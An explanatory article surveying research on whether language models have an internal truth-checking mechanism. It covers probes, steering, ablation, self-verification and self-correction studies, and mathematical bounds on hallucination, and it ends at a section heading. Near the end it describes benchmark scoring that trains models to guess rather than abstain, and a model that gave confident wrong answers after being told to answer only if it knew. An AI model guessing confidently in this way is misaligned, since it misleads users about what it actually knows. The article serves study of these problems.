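# Do language models contain a truth-checking mechanism? Self-verification and the evidence from interpretability

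## The claim that language models cannot check truth, and how it can be tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Chatbots such as ChatGPT draw a token from those probabilities, add it to the text and repeat until the answer is complete. Much of the resulting text is true, but some is hallucination, which is fluent text that is factually wrong or has no basis in what the model learned or in its prompt.

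A common explanation of hallucination is that language models have no internal means of checking their output. On this view, models produce all their output by statistical association, and truth plays no part in the process even when the output is true. Researchers can test this claim by asking a model to check its own answers, or by reading or altering the numbers inside the network. The claim has several versions, and what would count as finding a check depends on the version being tested.

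### Who holds the view

The best-known and bluntest version of this claim comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, they described a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contains only the forms, and that the text a language model generates is not based on a model of the world. If they are right, a language model cannot check whether a sentence is true, because it has nothing to compare the sentence with.

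In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) distinguishes two readings of the parrot description. On the first, it describes the model's task, which is to combine tokens according to how tokens are distributed in a body of text. This is trivially true, but it leaves open how the model does the task, and so whether it checks truth. On the second, it describes the model's algorithm, which is to look up stored patterns in something like an enormous table and draw from them at random, leaving no room for a check.

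In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the philosopher and AI researcher Murray Shanahan argues that a user who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking the model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. The same is true of a prompt about where Frodo Baggins returned after the ring was destroyed. One answer concerns a real event and the other a novel, but next-token prediction does not distinguish between them. Shanahan considers whether training might produce a more complex mechanism that deserves a word like "belief", and rejects the idea. Whatever the internal mechanisms are, he argues, they "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the words they predict, because the model has no access to any external reality against which to measure its words.

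People have often read this as saying that a model is just a next-token predictor. Shanahan (2024) rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* and regrets some of his wording. He says he was asking when it is appropriate to use words such as "belief", and he thinks it becomes more appropriate as developers add vision, tools and a body to the bare model. He does not specifically take back the sentence about sensitivity to truth, but his reason for it concerns the model's contact with the world, not whether some state inside the network varies with truth.

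The recent philosophical version of the claim is stronger. *Language Without Propositions* (Mácha, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, starts from the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark about neural networks that "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition". Mácha argues that a model must represent truth to avoid hallucination, and that truth belongs to propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Models, he says, represent meaning at the level of tokens and have no data structure that pairs a proposition with a truth value, so truth and falsity cannot constrain what they generate. He calls this the truth representation problem. He distinguishes it from the truth source problem, which is that neither the training data nor the user's prompt reliably supplies true statements. Solving one problem would not solve the other.

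Part of Mácha's evidence comes from attempts to edit facts in a trained model. De Cao and colleagues (2021) corrected a model's statement about the capital of Namibia to "Windhoek", and the correction also lowered the probability the model gave to "Moscow" as the capital of Russia. Mácha infers that the model has no dedicated place for a fact. The result suggests that facts share weights, the learned numbers that define the network. But the network could still contain a signal that varies with truth, because a signal spread across shared weights would also shift when someone edits them.

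Mácha also reports an argument from the theory of computation by Xu and colleagues (2024). In outline, they list all possible models as M1, M2, M3 and so on, and all possible prompts as s1, s2, s3 and so on. They then define a function f that gives the "correct" answer to each prompt, such that f(s1) differs from M1's output, f(s2) differs from the outputs of M1 and M2, and f(sk) differs from the outputs of the first k models. Model Mk is wrong on sk and every later prompt, so every model is wrong on infinitely many prompts and therefore cannot prevent all of its own hallucinations by checking itself. The proof is sound, but it concerns a function constructed so that every model on the list fails, and it rules out only a perfect check, not one that catches nine errors in ten. Mácha objects that the proof doesn't explain why models also hallucinate on tasks that have nothing to do with self-reference.

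### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Given a prompt such as "The capital of Namibia is", a transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

Each layer adds something to each hidden state, and two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one: a head working at "is" can give a large weight to "Namibia" and bring over part of what the state there contains. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) transform one token's hidden state without looking at the other tokens. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer takes a hidden state h and computes

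h′ = h + attention(h, states of earlier tokens)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the network converts the final token's hidden state into one score z for each token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j)

In training, developers run the network on existing text and adjust its weights to lower the loss, −log p(the token that came next in the text). If the text continues with "Windhoek" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at a probability of 0.9, it is 0.11. If the text contains a mistake, lowering the loss raises the probability the model gives to that mistake.

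The design includes no component for comparing a draft answer with a store of facts, or for judging whether the answer is true before the model outputs a token. Training on human preferences does not add one. Shanahan describes its result as a model of the same distribution, slightly skewed towards continuations that users and raters would approve of. This training rewards approval, although raters may well prefer true answers. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out long working before they answer, are a partial exception, because in mathematics and programming the reward often depends on whether the final answer is correct. But that reward does not specify how the network should reach a correct answer, or whether it should check anything on the way.

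### The objective and what it produces

Training may have produced a truth check even though the designers did not build one in. The loss specifies what the network should achieve, and the weights can take any form that achieves it.

Suppose the training data contains an old school test with the line "True or false: Windhoek is the capital of Namibia", followed by the answers. To predict the answers well, the network needs some internal state that differs between true and false statements about capitals. A state that varies with truth would also lower the loss on text in which one person corrects another, or in which a proof breaks off because a step was wrong. A model could therefore learn to check truth from statistics alone. Saying that it learned everything from statistics roughly describes its training, but saying that it contains no check is a separate hypothesis about the trained model.

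Training has given language models unexpected abilities before. In *Large Language Models*, an overview of his own work, Shanahan recalls that GPT-3 could pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt. He writes that he would not have expected such an ability to emerge from next-word prediction.

The clearest demonstration is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves from Othello games, with no rules and no picture of the board. The model produced legal moves 99.99% of the time. A look-up table might do that too, so they retrained the model on data with a quarter of the game tree missing and tested it on ordinary games. It still produced legal moves 99.98% of the time, although many of the positions were not in its training data. As Yetman argues, a table of stored sequences cannot explain this, just as a multiplication table that stops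 at 12 × 12 cannot give the answer to 13 × 12.

Learned structure can also be wrong in places. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a language model that Vafa and colleagues trained on New York taxi journeys. The model gave usable routes through Manhattan, but the street map they reconstructed from it contained flyovers and connections that do not exist. When the prompt included closures and diversions, the model proposed impossible routes. If training can produce a partly false street map that works most of the time, it can presumably also produce a check that works only in familiar conditions. The Othello and taxi models show that next-token training can build internal structure, but not that any of that structure concerns truth.

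### Four questions

If researchers found a signal inside a model that differs between its true and false answers, they would need more than that difference to show that the signal amounts to a check. Yetman offers four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature; the system can exploit that information; exploiting it enables robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances; and the state plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour, meaning it is one of the causes.

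Yetman illustrates this with a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink that the printer had in stock. Somebody who uses the map to find their way satisfies all four conditions with respect to the streets. The map does not represent the ink, because nobody's behaviour depends on what it reveals about the ink. If its owner could only use it to soak up spilled milk, it would represent nothing for them, even if it showed the streets accurately.

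For a supposed truth check, these four conditions lead to the first two questions below. The other two questions are needed because a state could satisfy all four conditions without being a distinct check or being about truth.

1. Is the information present? The standard measure is mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is what remains of it once Y is known. If X is whether an answer is true and Y is a hidden state, any value above zero means that the state carries some information about truth.
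2. Does the model use it? A signal can sit in the hidden states as a by-product that nothing later in the network reads. Yetman's conditions on behaviour and role belong here.
3. Is it separable from the process that produces the answer? A separable component is one that researchers can remove or alter while answer production stays largely intact. A model that is "unsure" only in the sense that its top two tokens have similar probabilities has a useful signal, but not a second process that inspects the work of the first.
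4. Does it track truth, or a proxy? Familiar statements tend to be true, and so do statements a model produces with high probability or repeats consistently when asked again. A detector of familiarity, confidence or consistency will therefore look like a detector of truth on most ordinary test sets.

Philosophers disagree about how much to require before saying that a state represents a property. Harding (2023) holds that the state must be able, in principle, to misrepresent it. Yetman leaves this condition out, because a mostly inaccurate map can still guide someone who only takes the highways. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), who focus on belief, require more. They say the state should be accurate, coherent (a statement and its negation should not both count as true) and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it. Coherence and uniformity are reasonable requirements for a truth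 check, since a proxy for truth will often fail them.

### Reading a hidden state with a probe

Researchers usually test whether hidden states contain information about a property, such as whether a statement is true, by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from those states. The toy example below shows how a probe works, using invented numbers and two-dimensional hidden states, though real ones have thousands of dimensions.

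| Statement | True? | Hidden state (x, y) | Score 2x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | yes | (4, 0) | 8 |
| The Moon orbits the Earth | yes | (3, 1) | 7 |
| Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon | yes | (2, 2) | 6 |
| Windhoek is the capital of Namibia | yes | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Humans use only 10% of their brains | no | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Lyon is the capital of France | no | (1, −1) | 1 |
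| The Moon orbits Mars | no | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Moscow is the capital of Namibia | no | (−1, 0) | −2 |

One simple way to build the probe is to subtract the average of the false states, (0.5, 0), from the average of the true ones, (2.5, 1). The difference, (2, 1), is a candidate truth direction, meaning a direction in the space of hidden states along which true and false statements separate. Each statement's score is its position along that direction, 2x + y.

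AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe gets 1.0. Four true and four false statements make 16 pairs. The true statements with scores of 8, 7 and 6 are each above all four false ones, which accounts for 12 pairs. The Windhoek statement, at 3, is above three false statements but below the one about brains, at 5. The true statement therefore scores higher in 15 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.94.

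The probe's accuracy depends on the cut-off. At 3.5, halfway between the two group averages, it misclassifies the statements about Windhoek and the brain and gets 6 out of 8 right. Half the statements are true, so uncertainty about a statement's truth starts at 1 bit. Knowing the verdict of a probe that is right three times in four reduces this to 0.81 bits, so the mutual information between verdict and truth is about 0.19 bits. A probe can have a high AUROC even though each yes-or-no verdict provides only a modest amount of information.

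Familiarity could explain the two errors. The myth that humans use 10% of their brains appears in print far more often than its correction, as Mácha notes, and Windhoek comes up less often than Paris. A probe that detected only how familiar a statement is could therefore produce the same ranking and the same AUROC of 0.94. To tell whether a probe detects truth or familiarity, researchers have to test it on unfamiliar true statements and familiar false ones. The Windhoek and brain statements are such a pair, and on them alone the toy probe's AUROC is 0.

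Researchers must test a probe on statements it was not trained on, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a linear probe can usually separate a few thousand points even if their labels are random. Training a second probe on random labels shows how much of the first probe's success is memorisation. A probe may also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Charles Jin, a doctoral student at MIT, faced this problem with a model he had trained on programs for a simulated robot. His probes could read off which way the robot was facing. According to Communications of the ACM, he changed the meaning of the programming language's instructions to see whether the probe would adapt. It did not, which implies that the model was tracking the robot and the probe was only reading the result.

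A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. As Yetman observes, a simple probe may find nothing only because it cannot compute everything that the network can. Even when a probe does find a signal, the model may not use it.

### Changing a hidden state to see what follows

Researchers test whether a model uses a signal by intervening on it. In steering, they add a vector to hidden states while the model runs and see whether the output changes as predicted. In the toy case, adding the truth direction (2, 1) to the state for "The Moon orbits Mars" moves the state from (0, 0) to (2, 1) and raises its score from 0 to 5. If the model now answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true, the direction has a causal effect. If nothing changes, the model may not use the signal, or the vector may have been too small or added at the wrong layer.

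Experiments on Othello-GPT showed that the model both represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe to read from the hidden states whether each square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When they added a vector that flipped one square in this representation, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. They also found that late in a game the model often settles on its next move before it computes the board, probably because nearly every empty square is legal by then. A model can therefore use a representation at some points and not at others.

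A steering vector may have effects that the researcher did not intend. One that turns "no" into "yes" might encode truth, or it might favour the word "yes". Researchers can distinguish these only by using questions where "no" affirms the statement. The strength of the steering also matters. Templeton and colleagues (2024) held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its original value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature has a causal effect, but weaker evidence about what it does at ordinary strength.

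Activation patching avoids some of this by using states the model itself produced. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves a hidden state, then runs it on "The capital of Namibia is" and replaces the corresponding hidden state with the saved one. If the output switches from "Windhoek" to "Paris", the saved state carries information that decides between the two answers. This result applies only to the chosen pair of prompts, and it can reflect any difference between them. For example, a patch from a run on a familiar true statement into a run on an unfamiliar false one would carry over familiarity as well as truth.

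Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a component. Researchers either set the component's output to zero or replace it with its average over many prompts. The average is often better because zeroing the output can put the network in a state that never otherwise occurs and break it for unrelated reasons. If the behaviour persists, the component may still have contributed to it. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down from a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time, when either alone would have burned it down. Neural networks have a lot of this redundancy, so researchers also have to ablate components together. They can combine patching and ablation to trace a circuit, which is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour.

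Ablation is also the most direct test of whether checking is separable from answering. If removing some attention heads leaves a model's answers as good as before but stops it from noticing its errors, those heads are a separable check. If the answers also get much worse, the heads may have served both purposes, or checking and answering may be one process. Harding proposes a useful control, which is to alter the signal for one property and see whether probes for other properties still work. If an edit to a supposed truth signal also disrupts the model's representation of what the statement is about, the edit has not isolated truth.

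### What no internal check could do

Even a model that passed all these tests could rely only on its weights and its context (the text or images it is currently processing). Shanahan gives the example of asking whether a pot is full of water. A person can walk over and look, but a simple chatbot can't, and none of its hidden states depends on how much water is in the pot.

An internal check can test an answer only against what the model absorbed in training and against the prompt. If the training data was wrong or out of date, the check will have the same faults. Mácha cites a finding that large text collections from before 2020 contained far more statements that Pluto is the ninth planet than that it is a dwarf planet. A model trained on such text could have a check that works perfectly and still approves the wrong answer. This is Mácha's truth source problem, and nothing researchers find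 inside the network would solve it.

Arithmetic and logic are different because whether 47 + 38 is 85 does not depend on anything outside the network, and a model can in principle check the answer by doing the sum again. Shanahan thinks a model's lack of contact with the world is no objection when it comes to deductive reasoning. But he says that to fully trust an unaided model's reasoning, one would have to reverse engineer the model and find a mechanism that follows the logic faithfully.

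Tools can give a model more information to work with. Google's AlphaProof writes proofs in the formal language Lean, and a separate program outside the network verifies each proof and has the model try again if it fails, according to Communications of the ACM. A chatbot that searches the web gets new evidence as more text in its context. If a retrieved page is wrong, a check inside the network can only compare it with information in the weights and the rest of the context.

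## What happens when a model is asked to check its own answer

The simplest way to look for an internal truth check is to have a model answer a question, show it the answer and ask whether the answer is correct. This procedure, called self-verification, does not require access to the model's hidden states. A model that does it well must contain some information about truth or a proxy for it. As with probes, failure is weaker evidence than success, because a model may contain the information without expressing it.

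### Asking for a probability

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested this on four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (learned weights). The models answered trivia questions, attempted arithmetic, school maths and programming problems, and filled in missing words in passages. A second prompt then repeated the question with the model's own answer and offered two options, (A) True and (B) False. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to (A), which they call P(True).

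The largest model's P(True) was noticeably higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no judged examples from the same task. Its values tended to be near 50%, and nearly all arithmetic answers scored above 50%, whether right or wrong. Adding 20 judged examples made the calibration reasonable. The examples improved AUROC much less, so the model apparently already tended to rank right answers above wrong ones and mostly needed the examples to calibrate its probabilities. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size.

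Models of every size were better at judging the answers of smaller models than those of larger ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, or that the model may be overconfident about them. Showing the model five of its own answers to a question before asking about one of them improved its judgement, at least when the answers were short. But if three of the five agree, the model can score well by favouring the majority answer, which is a test of consistency.

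Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.624 on school maths and 0.606 on filling in missing words. The models might only have learned which questions are hard for any model, so they compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data. On questions that only model A got right, A's average predicted chance of being correct was 46% and B's was 41%. On questions that only B got right, B's was 48% and A's was 41%. The predictions therefore depend slightly on what the particular model can answer.

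None of this separates truth from common opinion. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say".

### From judging to correcting

If a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, asking it to review and revise its work should raise its score. Several groups reported such gains in 2023. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated some of those experiments and found that the gains depended on outside help.

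Huang and colleagues tested a three-step procedure: the model answers, reviews its answer and writes feedback, then answers again using the feedback. In the earlier experiments, the researchers compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process as soon as the model was right. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds with this help and up to two without it, which is called intrinsic self-correction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

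| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised twice, no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | not tested | 36.5 |

If revision stops as soon as the answer is correct, it never replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so the score cannot fall. On a multiple-choice test, a model that switched options at random would also score higher under this rule.

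The drop in accuracy varied widely. GPT-3.5 fell 34 points on CommonsenseQA, or more than 400 of 1,221 questions. Huang and colleagues think the request for a review pushed the model towards other options, since the wrong ones often look relevant. For GPT-4-Turbo on GSM8K, the gentlest review prompt lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in a sample of 200. For the better models, it is fairer to say that review didn't help than that it did harm.

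These results need not contradict those of Kadavath and colleagues, because a model's check can be informative even when revising the flagged answers lowers its score. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 problems right (the numbers are invented). On review it flags 30 of its 50 errors and only 38 of its 950 correct answers. It then rewrites everything it flagged, and half the rewrites in each group are correct. This repairs 15 errors and spoils 19 correct answers, so its score falls from 95.0% to 94.6%. If it had declined to answer those 68 questions instead, its error rate on the rest would have dropped from 5% to about 2.1%. The more accurate a model already is, the fewer false alarms it takes for revision to lower its score, because there are fewer errors to repair.

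With the same amount of compute, generating more independent answers often works better than having a model review its answers. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate each other's answers to GSM8K problems. With nine responses per problem, debate reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for a single answer, but a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Voting doesn't require the model to judge whether any answer is true, because it relies only on right answers agreeing more often than wrong ones.

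### Where the help came from

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the self-correction studies published up to May 2024. For each study, it examines what information the feedback relied on and whether the first answer was the best the model could have given.

Two of the best-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, used the correct answers in some of their experiments. A third, Self-Refine, used weak prompts for the first answer and put fuller instructions in the request for feedback. Huang and colleagues reran one of its writing tasks. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. A fourth method, RARR, searched the web only when correcting, although it could have searched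 before answering.

Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no study had shown a model reliably correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. They made an exception for answers that break into parts, such as a list of names, because the model can check each item separately. They thought models had more trouble producing feedback on their own answers than acting on it.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) claims instead that self-correction works if the prompt is neutral and the temperature is zero, so that the model always picks its most probable token. It reports tests on four models and six datasets, without error bars. However, Huang and colleagues had already tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature, with a review prompt asking the model to assume the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". Accuracy still fell, so the two conditions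 may help but aren't enough.

Correction works when a reliable tool supplies the feedback. In Self-Debug, a model writes code, an interpreter runs it, and the model uses the result to repair the code. CRITIC gives models a code interpreter and web search. Their answers to maths and general knowledge questions improved with these tools but not without them.

A successful correction made with an external tool is poor evidence for a check inside the model, because the new information comes from the tool. The tools also guarantee different things. A proof assistant, a program that verifies formal proofs, confirms that each step follows from the rules, but not that the formal statement matches the original question. An interpreter shows what a program does on the inputs someone tried. A search result shows only whether a source agrees with the answer.

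### Comparing self-verification with plain likelihood

Self-verification requires an extra run of the model, and the probability the model gave its answer in the first run is already a measure of confidence. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked whether the extra run adds anything.

He tested five small open models on two multiple-choice sets. ARC-Challenge contains hard school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions. The model doesn't write an answer. Instead, the experimenter computes how probable each option's tokens are, in two ways:

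LL-SUM score = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(last token)

LL-AVG score = LL-SUM score ÷ number of tokens

LL-SUM penalises long options, since every extra token lowers the total, and LL-AVG corrects for length. Under each rule, the highest-scoring option is the model's answer, and its share of the probability among the options is the confidence. For self-verification, Phalod took the LL-AVG answer, asked the same model whether it was correct and recorded the probability of "True". These are the results for the strongest model, Qwen2.5-7B:

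| Test | Confidence signal | AUROC | Error rate on the more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | LL-AVG | 0.555 | 36.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-verification | 0.886 | 12.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | LL-SUM | 0.753 | 14.8% |
| TruthfulQA | LL-AVG | 0.593 | 39.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Self-verification | 0.667 | 35.1% |
| TruthfulQA | LL-SUM | 0.742 | 25.7% |

On the science questions, self-verification is a good signal, though much of its lead over LL-AVG is due to LL-AVG being barely better than guessing. Self-verification ranks answers better than LL-SUM does, but improves the error rate on the confident half by less than three points. On TruthfulQA, LL-SUM does clearly better and doesn't need a second run. The comparison with LL-SUM is not quite direct, because Phalod scored each likelihood rule on the answers that rule selected.

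Phalod suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood. If its training data repeats a myth, the familiarity that leads the model to give the myth as an answer can also lead it to rate the myth as true. The results for the smallest model, TinyLlama, fit this explanation. Its AUROC for self-verification on TruthfulQA was 0.363, below 0.5, so it tended to assign a higher P(True) to its wrong answers than to its correct ones. But the two tests differ in many ways, and Phalod presents the explanation as an interpretation, not a demonstrated mechanism. Rephrasing the verification request as an audit also raised a smaller Qwen model's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

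DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, one of the models tested, was trained on the outputs of a reasoning model. Self-verification did worse than LL-AVG on both tests with this model. This is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because the method never let the model write out its reasoning, and its accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 28%, about the same as guessing among four options.

### Training a model to check itself

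Huang and colleagues tested models that had no specific training in checking their answers, as did Phalod. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to check their answers using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

Researchers trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on maths problems. The first version was rewarded for solving a problem. The second also solved problems, but was rewarded only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. A separate program checked those solutions against the reference answers. Each training batch contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so the model could not succeed by always giving the same verdict.

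To measure checking, Chen and colleagues had the models judge solutions written by a different model:

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues found that practice at solving problems did not improve checking in the two smaller models, but it improved checking in the largest by 4.4 points, nearly as much as practice at checking did. Their conclusion that learning to solve problems does not improve checking therefore holds only for the smaller models. They tested no bigger models, so it is unknown whether the gap between the two kinds of practice narrows further with size.

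Models trained only to check answers became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. Across six maths tests, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% after training to check and 38.9% after training to solve. The version trained to check wrote solutions about a quarter as long. This suggests that checking and solving rely on many of the same mechanisms, at least in mathematics, where one way to check a solution is to work through the problem again.

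Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and asked the Qwen models to continue from there. The version trained to check its work recovered much more often than the others. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that even models not trained as reasoning models can recover from inserted errors. However, inserted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own because, as Kadavath and colleagues noted, a model already finds its own mistakes plausible.

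The general claim that language models cannot correct their own reasoning is therefore out of date. It described models from 2023 that reviewed their answers when prompted, and Kamoi and colleagues had already noted that large-scale training could change the result. Reasoning models now go back over their steps without being prompted. But Chen and colleagues cite analyses in which most of the apparent self-checking in such models had little influence on the final answer. Their own method also relied on reference answers during training, though not afterwards, and these are much easier to obtain in mathematics than in most subjects.

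### Is checking easier than producing?

For some problems, checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take an enormous amount of computation, while multiplying them to check takes almost none. Factual claims can't be checked this way, because nothing in the sentence "Windhoek is the capital of Namibia" shows whether it is true.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested the assumption on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models, two sizes from each of four families, on ten sentences about each fact. They then asked each model to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a given substance was the cure. Half the substances proposed in the second test were wrong, so a model that always said yes would score 50%.

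In all four model families, the ability to verify facts developed before the ability to produce them. At some stages of training, a model could judge whether a fact was correct at well above chance but almost never produce it. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented facts learned earlier collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off.

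They then rewrote the training sentences so that the disease had a different cure. When asked for the cure, the models switched to the new answer. When asked to verify an answer, they approved both the new cure and the old one. Approving both isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a disease can have two cures and the training sentences never said that the first had stopped working. But a model that verified by comparing a proposal with the answer it would now give should have rejected the old cure. Approval seems to depend partly on whether the model has seen the pairing before, rather than on whether the pairing is true.

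Larger models show the same order of development. Davidson and colleagues asked frontier models from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families about stock market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For events with little coverage, the models could neither produce nor verify the facts. With more coverage they could verify facts that they couldn't produce, and with plenty they could do both. With lottery numbers, which get the least lasting coverage, the models didn't fully reach that last stage for any year.

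Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers to be judged, whereas Phalod had each model judge its own. A model may easily reject a wrong answer that it would never have given, but its own wrong answer is one that its weights already make likely. Checking facts is easier than producing them when the answers are supplied, and this advantage can disappear when a model checks its own.

### A lower bound on error

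*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) links producing statements to checking them mathematically. It divides all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. In a classification task called Is-It-Valid, a classifier must tell valid statements from errors. Half the test items are valid statements, sampled as often as they occur in the training text, and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier if a statement counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

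For any base model, meaning a model that has had only next-token training, they prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it classifies as valid and those statements' share of the training distribution. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could lower its loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

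The classifier can fail in two ways, and both lead to errors in the output. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes produce it. If it rejects a valid statement, the model has given that statement very little probability. A calibrated model must then have put the missing probability on other low-probability statements, nearly all of which are errors.

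Take 100 people whom the training text mentions equally often, and suppose a model has learned 80 of their birthdays and has no information about the other 20. There are 100 valid statements and 364 × 100 = 36,400 errors, so the threshold is 1/36,400, or 0.00002747. The model gives each birthday it has learned a probability of 0.01, far above the threshold. For each of the other 20 people, it spreads 0.01 evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 0.00002740, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the 20 correct ones. It therefore misclassifies a fifth of the valid statements and none of the errors. Since valid statements make up half the test, the misclassification rate is 10%. The model is calibrated, so δ is 0, and the bound is

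2 × 0.10 − 100/36,400 − 0 = 19.7%

The actual error rate is 19.9%, because a fifth of the model's statements are about the 20 people, and 364 out of every 365 of those are wrong.

In practice nobody knows which facts a model has failed to learn, but the training data allows an estimate. Alan Turing showed that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be entirely new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of further requests should concern people whose birthdays don't appear at all. A model can only guess at those. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, had already derived a bound of this kind, and the 2025 paper extends it to prompts and to models that can say "I don't know". With N training examples, the new bound for birthdays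 is

error rate ≥ (share seen once) − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with at least 99% probability. For a share of 20%, no miscalibration and N = 100 million, it gives about 18%. For N = 1 million it gives less than 8%, so the rule of thumb that the error rate is at least the share seen once needs a very large sample.

The bound assumes that facts like birthdays follow no pattern, and it applies only to calibrated base models. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program with a fixed list of answers that otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The bound also doesn't rule out an internal check, because its classifier uses only the probability of each statement. In the birthday example, the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for people it has no information about and concentrates it on one date for the others. That difference can be used to detect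 when the model doesn't know a birthday, even though the model has no way to find the right date.

Whether a model acts on such a signal depends on its later training. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, so developers who train for high scores also train models to guess. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Behaviour like this cannot show whether the model lacked a signal of its own ignorance or had one and guessed anyway.

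"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is nine points, and a random guess at a birthday would lose almost nine points on average.

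## Directions in hidden states that separate true from false statements

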